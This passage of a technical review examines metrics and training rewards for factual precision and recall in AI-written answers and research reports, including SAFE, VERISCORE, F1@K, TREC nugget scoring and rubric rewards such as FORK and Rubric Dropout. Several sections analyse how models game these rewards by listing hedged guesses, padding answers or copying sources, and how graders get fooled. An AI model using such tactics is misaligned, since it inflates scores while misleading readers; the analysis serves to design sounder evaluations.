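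In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a method called SAFE. A language model writes a series of search queries for each claim and judges the claim from the snippets returned. SAFE also rewrites vague references and checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify. If that check removed the claims about card payments and Dublin, the paragraph's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.80 (4/5). Trivial or repeated claims can inflate precision. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

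Their own checker from 2024, VERISCORE, skips claims that it can't verify and reads the surrounding sentences to make each remaining claim self-contained from the start. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of 360 comparisons. (The final score, F1@K, combines factual precision with a form of recall.)

Song and colleagues also had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3 percent, and were inconclusive for the rest. VERISCORE treats both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that the claims are false or only that the search didn't find enough evidence.

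Claims about causes are especially hard to support. One of their examples is the claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm both the win and the reputation without confirming that the win strengthened the reputation. "The payment service went down because it ran out of database connections" also claims a cause. If the logs show that the connections ran out and the service failed, but no source states that one caused the other, a strict checker could label the claim unsupported. A report containing only that correct sentence would then score 0, while the paragraph of guesses would still score 0.86.

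### Checking whole research reports

The checkers from 2024 do badly on research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several on 621 sentences from 15 reports. SAFE labelled 55.9 percent correctly and VERISCORE 52.5 percent. The published figures imply that about 59 percent of the sentences were supported, so a checker that labelled everything "supported" would have been right more often than either. Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document, but these checkers read only snippets and tend to label a claim unsupported when the snippets are inconclusive.

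Their own checker summarizes whole documents, looks for details that the summaries left out, and searches again if it still has too little evidence. With GPT-4.1, it labelled 83.4 percent of the sentences correctly and cost about $1.16 per claim, or about $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered the accuracy to 76.3 percent.

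Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, have a much cheaper method. They check claims against the sources that the report cites, and the whole evaluation, which includes grading against a checklist, costs roughly $0.50 to $1.00 per report. The main difficulty is that many claims have no citation of their own. A report might cite a log when it gives the limit on database connections, and say two paragraphs later that the service reached the limit. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types to deal with this:

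- Type A claims have their own citation.
- Type B claims rely on a source cited earlier in the same section.
- Type C claims rely on a source cited in a previous section.
- Type D claims repeat or introduce other parts of the report.
- Type E claims need no citation.
- Type F claims have no source that the checker can identify.

For types B and C, a language model finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and applies that sentence's citations to the claim. The checker then reads the cited pages. It automates a human protocol that accepts a claim only if the source clearly and directly contains the claim's core facts, such as figures and causal links.

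The checker doesn't verify claims of types D, E and F, so they neither raise nor lower the factual score. "Expired certificates can cause outages" might well count as type E, and an uncited guess about attackers would probably be type F. A separate measure does cover how many of the claims that need evidence have any. Sorting claims by type is the least reliable step. The extractor found 89 to 92 percent of the claims that people had identified in two reports, but its F1 for assigning types was 65 to 69 percent.

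*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for evidence on both cited and uncited statements, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. The score is the share of all statements labelled right. Unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for all nine agents tested, so how the score counts them matters a lot. Perplexity's agent scored 58.9 percent, but would have scored 79.9 percent without the unknown statements. *DailyReport* (2026) also verifies claims by searching the web, but uses the factual items in its checklist to guide which claims to extract.

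A fourth approach is to check claims against everything the agent retrieved. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate claims that no retrieved document supports from claims that are supported but cite the wrong document.

The four papers that tested their checkers against human labels did so in different ways, so the results below aren't directly comparable.

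| Checker | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 100 claims, labelled by two people | F1 of up to 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 statements, labelled by four experts | 73% agreement |
| Huang and colleagues | 621 sentences, with labels that experts revised over several rounds | 83.4% accuracy, or 87.2% with GPT-5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | two public fact-checking datasets | 95.2% and 87.3% accuracy |

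The two people who labelled claims for Han and colleagues agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the labels were right. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among the other claims. Most of the test claims contained planted errors. The specialists got only 60.8 percent of the test claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after three more rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong checkers.

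When the checker disagrees with a human expert, the checker is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues had an expert re-examine 20 disputed statements, and the checker was right on 70 percent of them. But the expert had help from GPT-5.2, so the second opinion wasn't fully independent of AI judgement.

A claim can be false even when a source supports it. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checks the full chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability. DEER comes fairly close, since it rates both the reliability of sources and their support for claims.

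### True, relevant and correct

Factual precision measures only whether each claim is true. Even a perfect claim checker would accept "Expired certificates can cause outages" whether or not a certificate expired on 4 March. The engineer would still need to know whether the claim is relevant to the question and whether it is the correct answer.

In the table below, a claim is relevant if it bears on why the service went down, and correct if it identifies the actual cause.

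| Claim | True | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments since 2015 | yes | no | no |
| Servers in Dublin | yes | no | no |
| Expired certificates can cause outages | yes | yes | no |
| Full disks can cause outages | yes | yes | no |
| Services sometimes run out of database connections | yes | yes | yes |
| A faulty update may have been responsible | yes | yes | no |
| Attackers may have been responsible | not supported | yes | no |
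| Share that pass | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

A stricter judge would fail the paragraph on correctness too and give it 0, because it states only that payment services sometimes run out of database connections, not that this one did.

Some of the checkers do test relevance. Min and colleagues let human annotators label facts as irrelevant, and these facts count against the score. Perplexity's search-based system scored 71.5 percent, and would have scored about 85 percent without its irrelevant facts, many of which it had copied from search results. But annotators used the label only for facts clearly unrelated to the request, so it would apply to the servers in Dublin but probably not to the expired certificates.

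Zhan and colleagues measured something similar for research agents. They broke each question into its requirements and calculated the share that the agent's search steps never addressed. For example, an agent asked for full-time jobs might ignore "full-time". They tested six agents on 100 questions chosen because they tended to cause errors, and the results show that an agent can do well on truth and poorly on relevance, or the reverse. Perplexity's agent had the lowest rate of fabricated claims, at 9.8 percent, but neglected 18 percent of the requirements. OpenAI's agent fabricated more, at 14.6 percent, but neglected only 4 percent.

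To test whether the listed causes are correct, and not just relevant, a checker could rewrite each one as a statement about the outage, such as "an expired certificate caused the outage on 4 March", and look for evidence. Wrong guesses would then lower the paragraph's score, but so would justified hedges. The checker would also need evidence about that night, which a web search is unlikely to find.

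### When saying little pays

Training on factual precision alone would encourage reports that make too few claims, the opposite problem from hedged enumeration. A report that said only that the shop has taken card payments since 2015 would score 1.00. Listing only the most probable of the ten candidate causes from earlier gives the highest expected precision, 0.90, but leaves out at least two of the three true causes.

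Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or declining to answer. Their average leaves out biographies that a model declined to write. ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of them, and counting these as zero would lower its score from 58.3 to 50.0 percent.

Wang and colleagues also rated each report's coverage of its topic out of 10, and their results show how much a precision score can leave out. All the agents below are from 2025.

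| Agent | Statements per report | Right statements | Share right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 76.4% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 76.6% | 9.2 |
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 82.3% | 7.2 |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 58.9% | 8.2 |

DeepSeek's and Gemini's agents had almost the same precision, but Gemini's reports contained about three and a half times as many correct statements. They contained about 20 wrong or unknown statements each, compared with about six in DeepSeek's. Which report is better depends on what the reader needs, and the precision score doesn't help with that choice. Longer reports weren't always less precise. Manus made more than twice as many statements as DeepSeek, and a higher share of them were correct.

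### Recall weighted by importance

One remedy is to measure what a response leaves out. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They retrieve documents for the question, have a language model extract facts from each passage, and merge the duplicates, rather than using a checklist written by experts.

A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and on salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If a fact $f$ has relevance $r$ and salience $s$, its importance is

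$$\text{imp}(f)=\alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. The method keeps the most important facts as its reference list. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the response covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for the outage on 4 March contains three facts, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1.

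| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service ran out of database connections | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| The outage lasted three hours | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| The shop's support line received 400 calls | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A report that gives only the duration and the number of calls has an ordinary recall of 2/3, or 0.67, but a weighted recall of 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. A report that gives only the cause has an ordinary recall of 0.33 and a weighted recall of 0.57, so it scores higher than the first report when recall is weighted.

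Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them small, on biographies and two other sets of long-answer questions. With all facts weighted equally, precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The gap was widest on LongForm, a varied set of writing tasks, where precision ranged from 20 to 33 percent and recall from 4 to 9 percent. The models covered a few highly important facts better than the full list.

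The three exceptions were on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact, with 44.4 percent recall and 28.6 percent precision. GPT-4o-mini made about five, with 42.6 percent recall and 38.6 percent precision. Gemini's longer answers therefore had less than two percentage points more recall and ten points less precision.

Precision on biographies was only 6 to 14 percent, far below the 58.3 percent that Min and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the failing claims lacked support in the retrieved documents but didn't contradict them, so the low absolute figures may largely reflect how little evidence the search returned. Recall has the same problem, because a fact missing from the retrieved documents can't get onto the reference list.

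The method's definition of coverage may be its most useful part for scoring hedged lists. A response covers a fact only if a careful reader, relying only on the response, would be confident that the fact is true. "Payment services sometimes run out of database connections" doesn't meet that standard, so the paragraph of five guesses would have a recall of 0. The agent could get credit for the cause by stating all five guesses as facts, but the four false statements would lower its factual precision.

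## Combining precision with recall, and capping recall

An agent can raise a recall-only score by listing everything and a precision-only score by saying very little. Developers can combine precision and recall, and the method they choose determines how likely a candidate must be to be worth listing. The ten candidate causes from earlier, exactly three of which are true, can illustrate this. Their probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

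### A fixed charge for each wrong cause

The simplest rule gives one point for each true cause on the list and subtracts $L$ points for each wrong one. Adding a candidate with probability $p$ changes the expected score by $p - L(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Charge for a wrong cause | Probability needed | Best list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.048 | all ten |
| 0.2 | above 0.17 | top five |
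| 0.5 | above 0.33 | top three |
| 2 | above 0.67 | top two |

A developer can set the penalty for a wrong claim based on how much each kind of error harms the reader. In the earlier comparison of wasted hours, the penalty is 1/20 if a missed cause wastes 20 times as many hours as a wrong one, and 1/2 if it wastes twice as many.

The required probability is the same for every candidate on every question. If no candidate reaches it, the best list is empty, so an agent with no useful evidence does best to say that it has none.

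The raw total has no fixed maximum, because an outage with ten causes is worth up to ten points and an outage with one cause is worth only one. Dividing by the number of true causes sets the maximum at 1 and doesn't change which candidates are worth listing. Scores can still fall far below zero. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong candidate, the list of ten, with three right and seven wrong, gets (3 − 14)/3, or about −3.7.

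### F1 and F-beta

An F-measure always stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a list names $n$ causes, $h$ of them true, for an outage with $m$ true causes. Its precision $P$ is $h/n$ and its recall $R$ is $h/m$, so

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,h}{n+\beta^2 m}$$

With beta equal to 1 and three true causes, the expected score is twice the expected number of hits, divided by three more than the number of candidates listed. Listing only the most probable candidate gives an expected score of 0.45, and listing the top three gives the highest, 4.2/6 = 0.70. Adding a fourth lowers it slightly, to 0.69, and listing all ten lowers it to 6/13 = 0.46.

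The formula also shows when an extra candidate pays. Adding one increases the expected numerator by $(1+\beta^2)p$ and the denominator by 1. A fraction goes up only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so the candidate raises the expected score $F$ when

$$p > \frac{F}{1+\beta^2}$$

An agent that considers candidates from most to least probable should stop at the first one that fails this test. At that point, $F$ is the highest score it can expect.

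| Beta | Best list | Its expected score | Score for all ten | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top three | 0.70 | 0.46 | above 0.35 |
| 1.25 | top four | 0.71 | 0.52 | above 0.28 |
| 2 | top five | 0.76 | 0.68 | above 0.15 |
| 3 | top eight | 0.83 | 0.81 | above 0.08 |
| 5 | all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 | above 0.04 |

A recall-weighted F-measure therefore permits more guessing by design. With beta at 3, listing all ten lowers the agent's score by only 0.02, and with beta at 5 the full list scores highest again, as it did under the coverage reward.

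With a beta of 2 and the cutoff of 0.15 in this example, leaving out a true cause counts as about 5.5 times as bad as adding a wrong one. People often describe a beta of 2 as making recall twice as important as precision, which is easy to misread as making an omission only twice as bad.

Chen and colleagues trained models to select passages from long documents using several values of beta, and a beta of 2 gave the best results on a test of long-document questions. Lower values made the models leave out passages they needed, and higher values made them include too much irrelevant text. Naming a wrong cause in a report does more harm than selecting an unneeded passage, so a lower beta may suit reports better.

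### The published threshold and its assumptions

The F1 version of this cutoff is known for classifiers, programs that decide whether a label applies to each item. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier gets its best F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half that best F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff can't exceed 0.5. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same cutoff in a few lines of calculus.

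The proof assumes we know how the classifier's scores are distributed for items that deserve the label and for items that don't. The simple "half of F1" form also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that the label applies to 30 percent of the items given a probability of 0.3.

Lipton and colleagues only remark that their results extend to other values of beta. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) covers those values and shows that a cutoff on the true probabilities achieves the best F-beta. Any other scores that put the items in the same order work equally well with the right cutoff. So an agent whose probabilities are poor could still produce the best list if it ranks the candidates correctly and somebody else sets the cutoff.

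The derivation for the ten causes assumes that the number of true causes is known, though the candidates don't have to be independent. If that number is uncertain, the cutoff can be slightly wrong. Suppose an expired certificate was certainly one cause of an outage, and there is a 45 percent chance that a lack of database connections was a second one. Naming only the certificate has an expected F1 of 0.85, and naming both has an expected F1 of 0.82. Naming the second cause lowers the expected score even though its probability is above the cutoff of 0.425, which is half of 0.85.

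### When the agent knows very little

Less obviously, F1 can reward listing every candidate, and this weakness matters more for hedged enumeration. If the agent has no evidence about the outage, each of the ten candidates has a probability of 0.3. Naming one cause then has an expected F1 of 0.15, naming three has 0.30, and naming all ten has 0.46, the highest of any list.

Lipton and colleagues proved this more generally. If a classifier gives every item the same probability of having a label, it gets its highest expected F1 by applying the label to every item, however rare the label is. They give the example of a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If the system is scored by its average F1 across labels and loses the information that predicts a rare label, it scores best by applying that label frequently.

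This happens because the cutoff depends on the other candidates. A candidate with probability 0.3 stays off the list in the first outage, where the cutoff is 0.35, but goes on the list in the outage with no evidence, where the cutoff is 0.23. F1 is therefore most lenient toward guessing when the agent has the least evidence, since an empty list scores zero and a bad guess can't score lower.

Checking a healthy disk takes the engineer just as long when the agent knows less, though a complete list may be all that anyone could offer in that situation. If a missed cause wastes twice as much time as a wrong one, a candidate with probability 0.3 isn't worth checking in either outage. Listing it lowers the expected score in both outages under a fixed penalty of 0.5 per wrong claim, but in only one under F1.

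A developer who is testing a finished agent can reduce the problem by pooling the lists from all the questions and computing a single F1, which makes the cutoff the same for every question. If nine outages resemble the first one and the agent has no evidence about a tenth, the best pooled F1 is about 0.66. The cutoff is then 0.33, and none of the ten blind guesses about the tenth outage is worth including. However, pooling gives more weight to questions with many true causes, and it doesn't suit a training reward that has to score each report separately.

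### Length in place of precision

Evaluators of search systems faced a similar choice more than twenty years ago. In 2003, TREC, a series of evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" to its question-answering track. Human assessors listed facts about each subject, called nuggets, and marked as vital the ones that a good answer had to contain. Recall was the share of the vital nuggets in the answer. Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned the entire document collection, but a pilot study had shown that assessors couldn't reliably count all the facts in a response, which they would need to do to measure precision. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, therefore used length as a crude substitute for precision. The pilot combined the two measures with a beta, or weight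 on recall, of 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary. TREC kept that value in 2003 but lowered it to 3 in 2004 because 5 had favoured recall too heavily, according to *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005). The nugget method is still in use. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original definition, and *KARL* (2026) scores search agents by how many nuggets their answers contain.

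The length rule gives an answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget that it contains, vital or not. If the answer is $\ell$ characters long and its allowance is $a$, then

$$\text{precision}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell \le a\\[2pt] a/\ell & \text{if } \ell > a\end{cases}$$

Nuggets that aren't vital add to the allowance but not to recall, so an answer doesn't lose points for including them.

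The choice of beta changed the pilot's rankings. With beta at 5, a system whose answers averaged 165 characters came fourth out of eight. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, that system rose to first, and the system with the longest answers, at 1,237 characters, dropped from sixth to last.

Like the length penalty in HealthBench Professional, the allowance does little to penalize short guesses. "It may also have been a full disk" has about 27 characters without spaces, so ten hedges of that size take up about 270. If three of them match nuggets, the allowance is 300 characters and precision is 1. If those three are the only vital nuggets, the overall score is also 1. If the agent instead wrote 300 characters of evidence for each of the ten causes, precision would fall to 0.1 and the score to 0.53 with beta at 3. The allowance was still a reasonable check on systems that copied long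 extracts from news articles.

TREC scored list questions differently, using ordinary F1, as Voorhees describes in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. Each correct answer earned credit once, but every item a system returned counted towards the length of its list, so repeats and wrong guesses both lowered precision.

### Counting supported claims up to K

Language models later made it practical to split a long answer into claims and count them, so evaluators no longer needed a substitute for precision. But recall still required a list of required facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that it is usually impossible to list every claim an ideal long answer should include. For the LongFact questions, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by choosing a number, K, and giving full recall to any answer with at least K supported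 claims.

If an answer makes $n$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

With K at 32, a report with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.59, which gives a score of 0.73. A report with 36 supported claims out of 40 has full recall and scores 0.95. A report with 84 supported claims out of 120 also has full recall, but its precision is 0.70, so it scores 0.82. It has 48 more supported claims than the second report, but they don't raise its recall, and its 36 unsupported claims lower its score.

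Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(n+K)$. This is the F1 formula from the ten-causes example, with K in place of the number of true causes, so the same cutoff applies. The report with 20 claims gains on average from any further claim with more than about a 37 percent chance of being supported. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall is at its maximum and only precision affects the score. To avoid lowering the expected score, a new claim must then be at least as likely to be supported as the existing claims are on average. For the report with 40 claims, that is a chance of roughly 90 percent or more.

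F1@K therefore removes the incentive to add doubtful claims beyond K. Below K, it still leaves a good deal of room for guessing.

### Choosing K

The value of K can decide which of the three reports wins.

| Supported claims | Precision | Score, K = 10 | Score, K = 32 | Score, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 84 of 120 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

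If K is too low, nearly every report has full recall and the score depends almost entirely on precision, so a report that leaves out most of what the reader needs can still score very well. Setting K too high penalizes complete answers to narrow questions. With K at 64, a report that gives all 15 useful facts about an outage and nothing else would score 0.38, and the agent would have to pad the report to score higher.

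Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, using the median number of claims their checker extracted from all the models' answers. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary requests users had sent to ChatGPT. The method adapts to the subject, but it relies on the models already writing answers of about the right length. Adding several wordy models to the comparison can raise K and lower the scores of shorter answers, even though those answers haven't changed. The median also includes unsupported claims, so an answer with the median number of claims gets full recall only if all of them are supported.

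Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and penalizes short, direct answers when other models add extra information. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 across six sets of questions, while the November version wrote about 9 sentences and averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to lower recall from the shorter answers.

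Marinescu and colleagues also used medians, but they took all the test answers for each set of questions from a single source. When an answer makes exactly K claims, its F1@K equals its precision. In their results for biographies and history questions, average precision and average F1@K never differed by more than 0.02, so recall added almost no information to the score.

Scores with different values of K aren't comparable, even on the same questions. Song and colleagues used K = 32 for LongFact, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used K = 64. An answer with 32 claims, all supported, would score 1.00 with K = 32 and 0.67 with K = 64. Publishing scores for several values of K, along with precision and the number of supported claims, would make results much easier to compare.

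### Supported claims and required ones

The main limit of F1@K is that its recall counts any supported claims, so it doesn't test whether an answer contains the important ones. The paragraph of guesses about the 4 March outage contains seven claims, and a lenient checker marked six as supported. With K at 6, the paragraph scores 0.92 although it doesn't give the cause of the outage. A report containing only the sentence "the service went down because it ran out of database connections" scores 0.29, even if the checker accepts it.

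Measuring recall over a checklist reverses the order of the paragraph and the one-sentence report. The paragraph covers none of the three reference facts listed earlier for this outage, so its F1 is zero. The one-sentence report has a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1, so its F1 is 0.50.

Li, Wang and colleagues used both kinds of recall. They trained models with a reward for covering a list of verified facts, but tested them with recall up to K. On LongFact, their method raised one model's average recall from 0.61 to 0.78 with K at 64. Its answers therefore contained at least about 50 supported claims on average, but the score doesn't measure how many of those claims a reader needed.

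Precision and recall can be combined when the required facts are known in advance. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* includes a task in which a model must write a text containing every claim in a given set and no others. In that task, K is the number of claims in the set. For open questions, someone has to build the list of required facts first, as Jafari and colleagues do from retrieved documents.

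Matching a report to such a list can be hard because several claims may cover one fact together. One sentence might say that the database allowed 200 connections, and another that all 200 were in use when the service failed. *LongRecall* (2025) counts a reference fact as covered if one or more of the answer's facts imply it. It notes that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and a report with 20 claims has about a million.

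Another problem with combining recall over a checklist with the precision of a whole report is that true background claims dilute the effect of wrong guesses. The earlier report made 20 plain claims, 18 of them right, and listed ten hedged causes, three of them true. Even if the checker reads every hedge as a statement of the cause, this report has an F1 of 0.82. The report with the same 20 claims and three plainly stated causes, two of them true, has an F1 of only 0.75.

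Computing precision over the listed causes alone gives the opposite result: the ten-cause list scores 0.46 and the three-cause list 0.67. This requires the grader to identify every statement that proposes a cause, including hedged ones, and count each as a listed cause.

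## Training rewards that charge for wrong or needless claims

The easiest way to make a coverage reward penalize wrong claims is to change the checklist, because the grader and scoring formula can stay the same. Ryu and colleagues compared several such changes with their own reward, FORK, which checks an answer sentence by sentence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, on the same 12,519 medical questions.

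### General criteria and heavier weights

In one run, Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every checklist. One requires every part of the answer to be necessary, with nothing "included only to sound thorough". The other requires every claim to be correct and supported, and rules out overconfidence.

A list of ten possible causes should fail both criteria, but each criterion is a single yes-or-no mark for the whole report. If the engineer added them to the checklist at a weight of 2 each, the ten-cause report would score 9/14, or 0.64. The shorter report, with two causes and the length of the outage, would score 12/14, or 0.86. But if the shorter report contained one small mistake and one needless sentence, it would lose both marks and score 8/14, or 0.57, and the ten-cause report would again score higher. Once a report has failed, further wrong causes don't lower its score. Long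 answers from a small model probably fail nearly every time, and a criterion that every answer in a group fails can't affect GRPO training.

In another run, the grader raised the weights of absence criteria, under instructions to make a violation subtract at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more presence criteria. A heavier weight on "does not suggest a cyberattack" would deter that guess, but not the guess about a full disk, which no criterion forbids. The grader also chose the weights while reading a single answer, so two answers to the same question could be scored with different weights, which makes comparisons within a group less fair.

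### Criteria written during training

A fixed checklist can't penalize a fault that nobody expected. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry example. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the checklist gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about how the milky solid dissolves in acid still gets full marks.

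OnlineRubrics has a language model compare an answer from the model in training with one from a control, such as the model before training, and turn the differences into new criteria with positive weights. By default, it compares eight pairs of answers for each question and ends up with about eight new criteria. In its developers' own tests, it beat training on fixed checklists by up to 8 percent.

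OnlineRubrics might penalize or reward a hedged list, depending on how the language model describes the difference between a report that names three causes and one that names ten. The criterion "names only causes that the logs support" would penalize the longer list, while "considers a wide range of causes" would reward it. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, OnlineRubrics produced the highest recall of any reward but hardly improved precision.

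| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage with heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |

Precision here is the share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without the checklist, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's. None of the three changes brought precision near the base model's level. The general criteria reduced the share of absence criteria that the answers met, from 37.2 percent under plain coverage to 34.0 percent.

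Shao and colleagues revise the checklist of a research agent in a similar way, but they give their language model all the answers in a group along with the search results. The model writes positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations score as precise. After each round, the method deletes any revised criterion on which all the answers got the same score and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations. The initial criteria, which come from a web search before training, stay throughout.

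This method could catch hedged lists before they appear in every report. If half the reports in a group of 16 listed unsupported causes, scores on a criterion against doing so would have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible. If only one report did, the standard deviation would be 0.24, and other criteria might replace this one. If all 16 did, it would be zero and the method would delete the criterion. Deleting it would make no difference at that step, but the language model would have to write it again once a report without unsupported causes appeared.

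Without the revisions, the agent's average score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The tests included in that average rely heavily on checklists, so the higher score with the revisions doesn't show that the agent made fewer needless claims.

### Looking for gaps before training

A developer can also look for loopholes in the checklist and fix them before any model trains on it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms the fault, and another model repairs the checklist. These steps repeat for up to seven rounds. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original checklist covers only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check.

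An attacker searching for bad answers that get full marks should find the ten-cause report quickly. How much the repair helps depends on its wording. "States that the disk was healthy" would address only one wrong cause, while "names no cause without evidence from the logs" would address all of them. In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, scoring with the repaired checklists favored the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for checklists that a model wrote in a single pass. The pairs weren't chosen to test hedged lists.

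*DEEPRUBRIC* tested how well checklists detect false statements by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible wrong ones and checking whether the original scored higher. Checklists built from an organized tree of evidence missed the change in 6.1 percent of pairs, compared with 13.2 percent for checklists written from the question and a search. But replacing a right fact can remove something the checklist requires. A hedged list keeps the right facts and adds wrong ones, so the same checklists could easily miss the errors.

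### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn to game a criterion if meeting it is rewarded at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by randomly leaving out 30 to 50 percent of the criteria each time they calculate the reward. They score all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and they use the full checklist in the final tests.

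The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model regraded their answers every 20 training steps. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 percent and then fell, while its score from the training grader kept rising. Late in training, the average was 28.2 percent with the full checklist and 30.1 percent with half the criteria dropped. On ResearchQA, it was 50.4 percent with the full checklist and 57.4 percent with half dropped. The peaks were about the same either way, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline.

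Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three differently worded criteria all cover the expired certificate, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the scores, with an average of 27.0 percent on HealthBench-Hard.

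Dropout reduced the number of criteria that the training grader credited and the stronger grader rejected, but it probably wouldn't discourage a hedged list. Suppose a checklist has six equally weighted criteria and each training step drops three. A long list that meets all six always scores 1.00. A shorter report that meets four of them scores 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on which criteria remain, so it can tie with the long list but never beat it. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropout leaves the relative advantages of the answers unchanged and only adds noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which isn't the case for a list that covers everything.

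### How FORK scores a report

FORK leaves the checklist alone and adds a measure of precision to the reward. Ryu and colleagues calculate it in seven steps:

1. A language model splits the report into units of about one sentence each. It replaces unclear pronouns and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The weighted share of criteria met is the report's recall.
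3. For each criterion that the report meets, the grader lists the units that justify the mark.
4. Each of these criteria has one credit, which the method divides equally among its units.
5. The grader looks at the credits and sets a threshold for this report. A unit below the threshold is unnecessary, and so is a later unit that only repeats an earlier one.
6. The grader checks separately whether each unit is correct. A single wrong claim makes the whole unit incorrect.
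7. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and an F-beta score combines it with recall.

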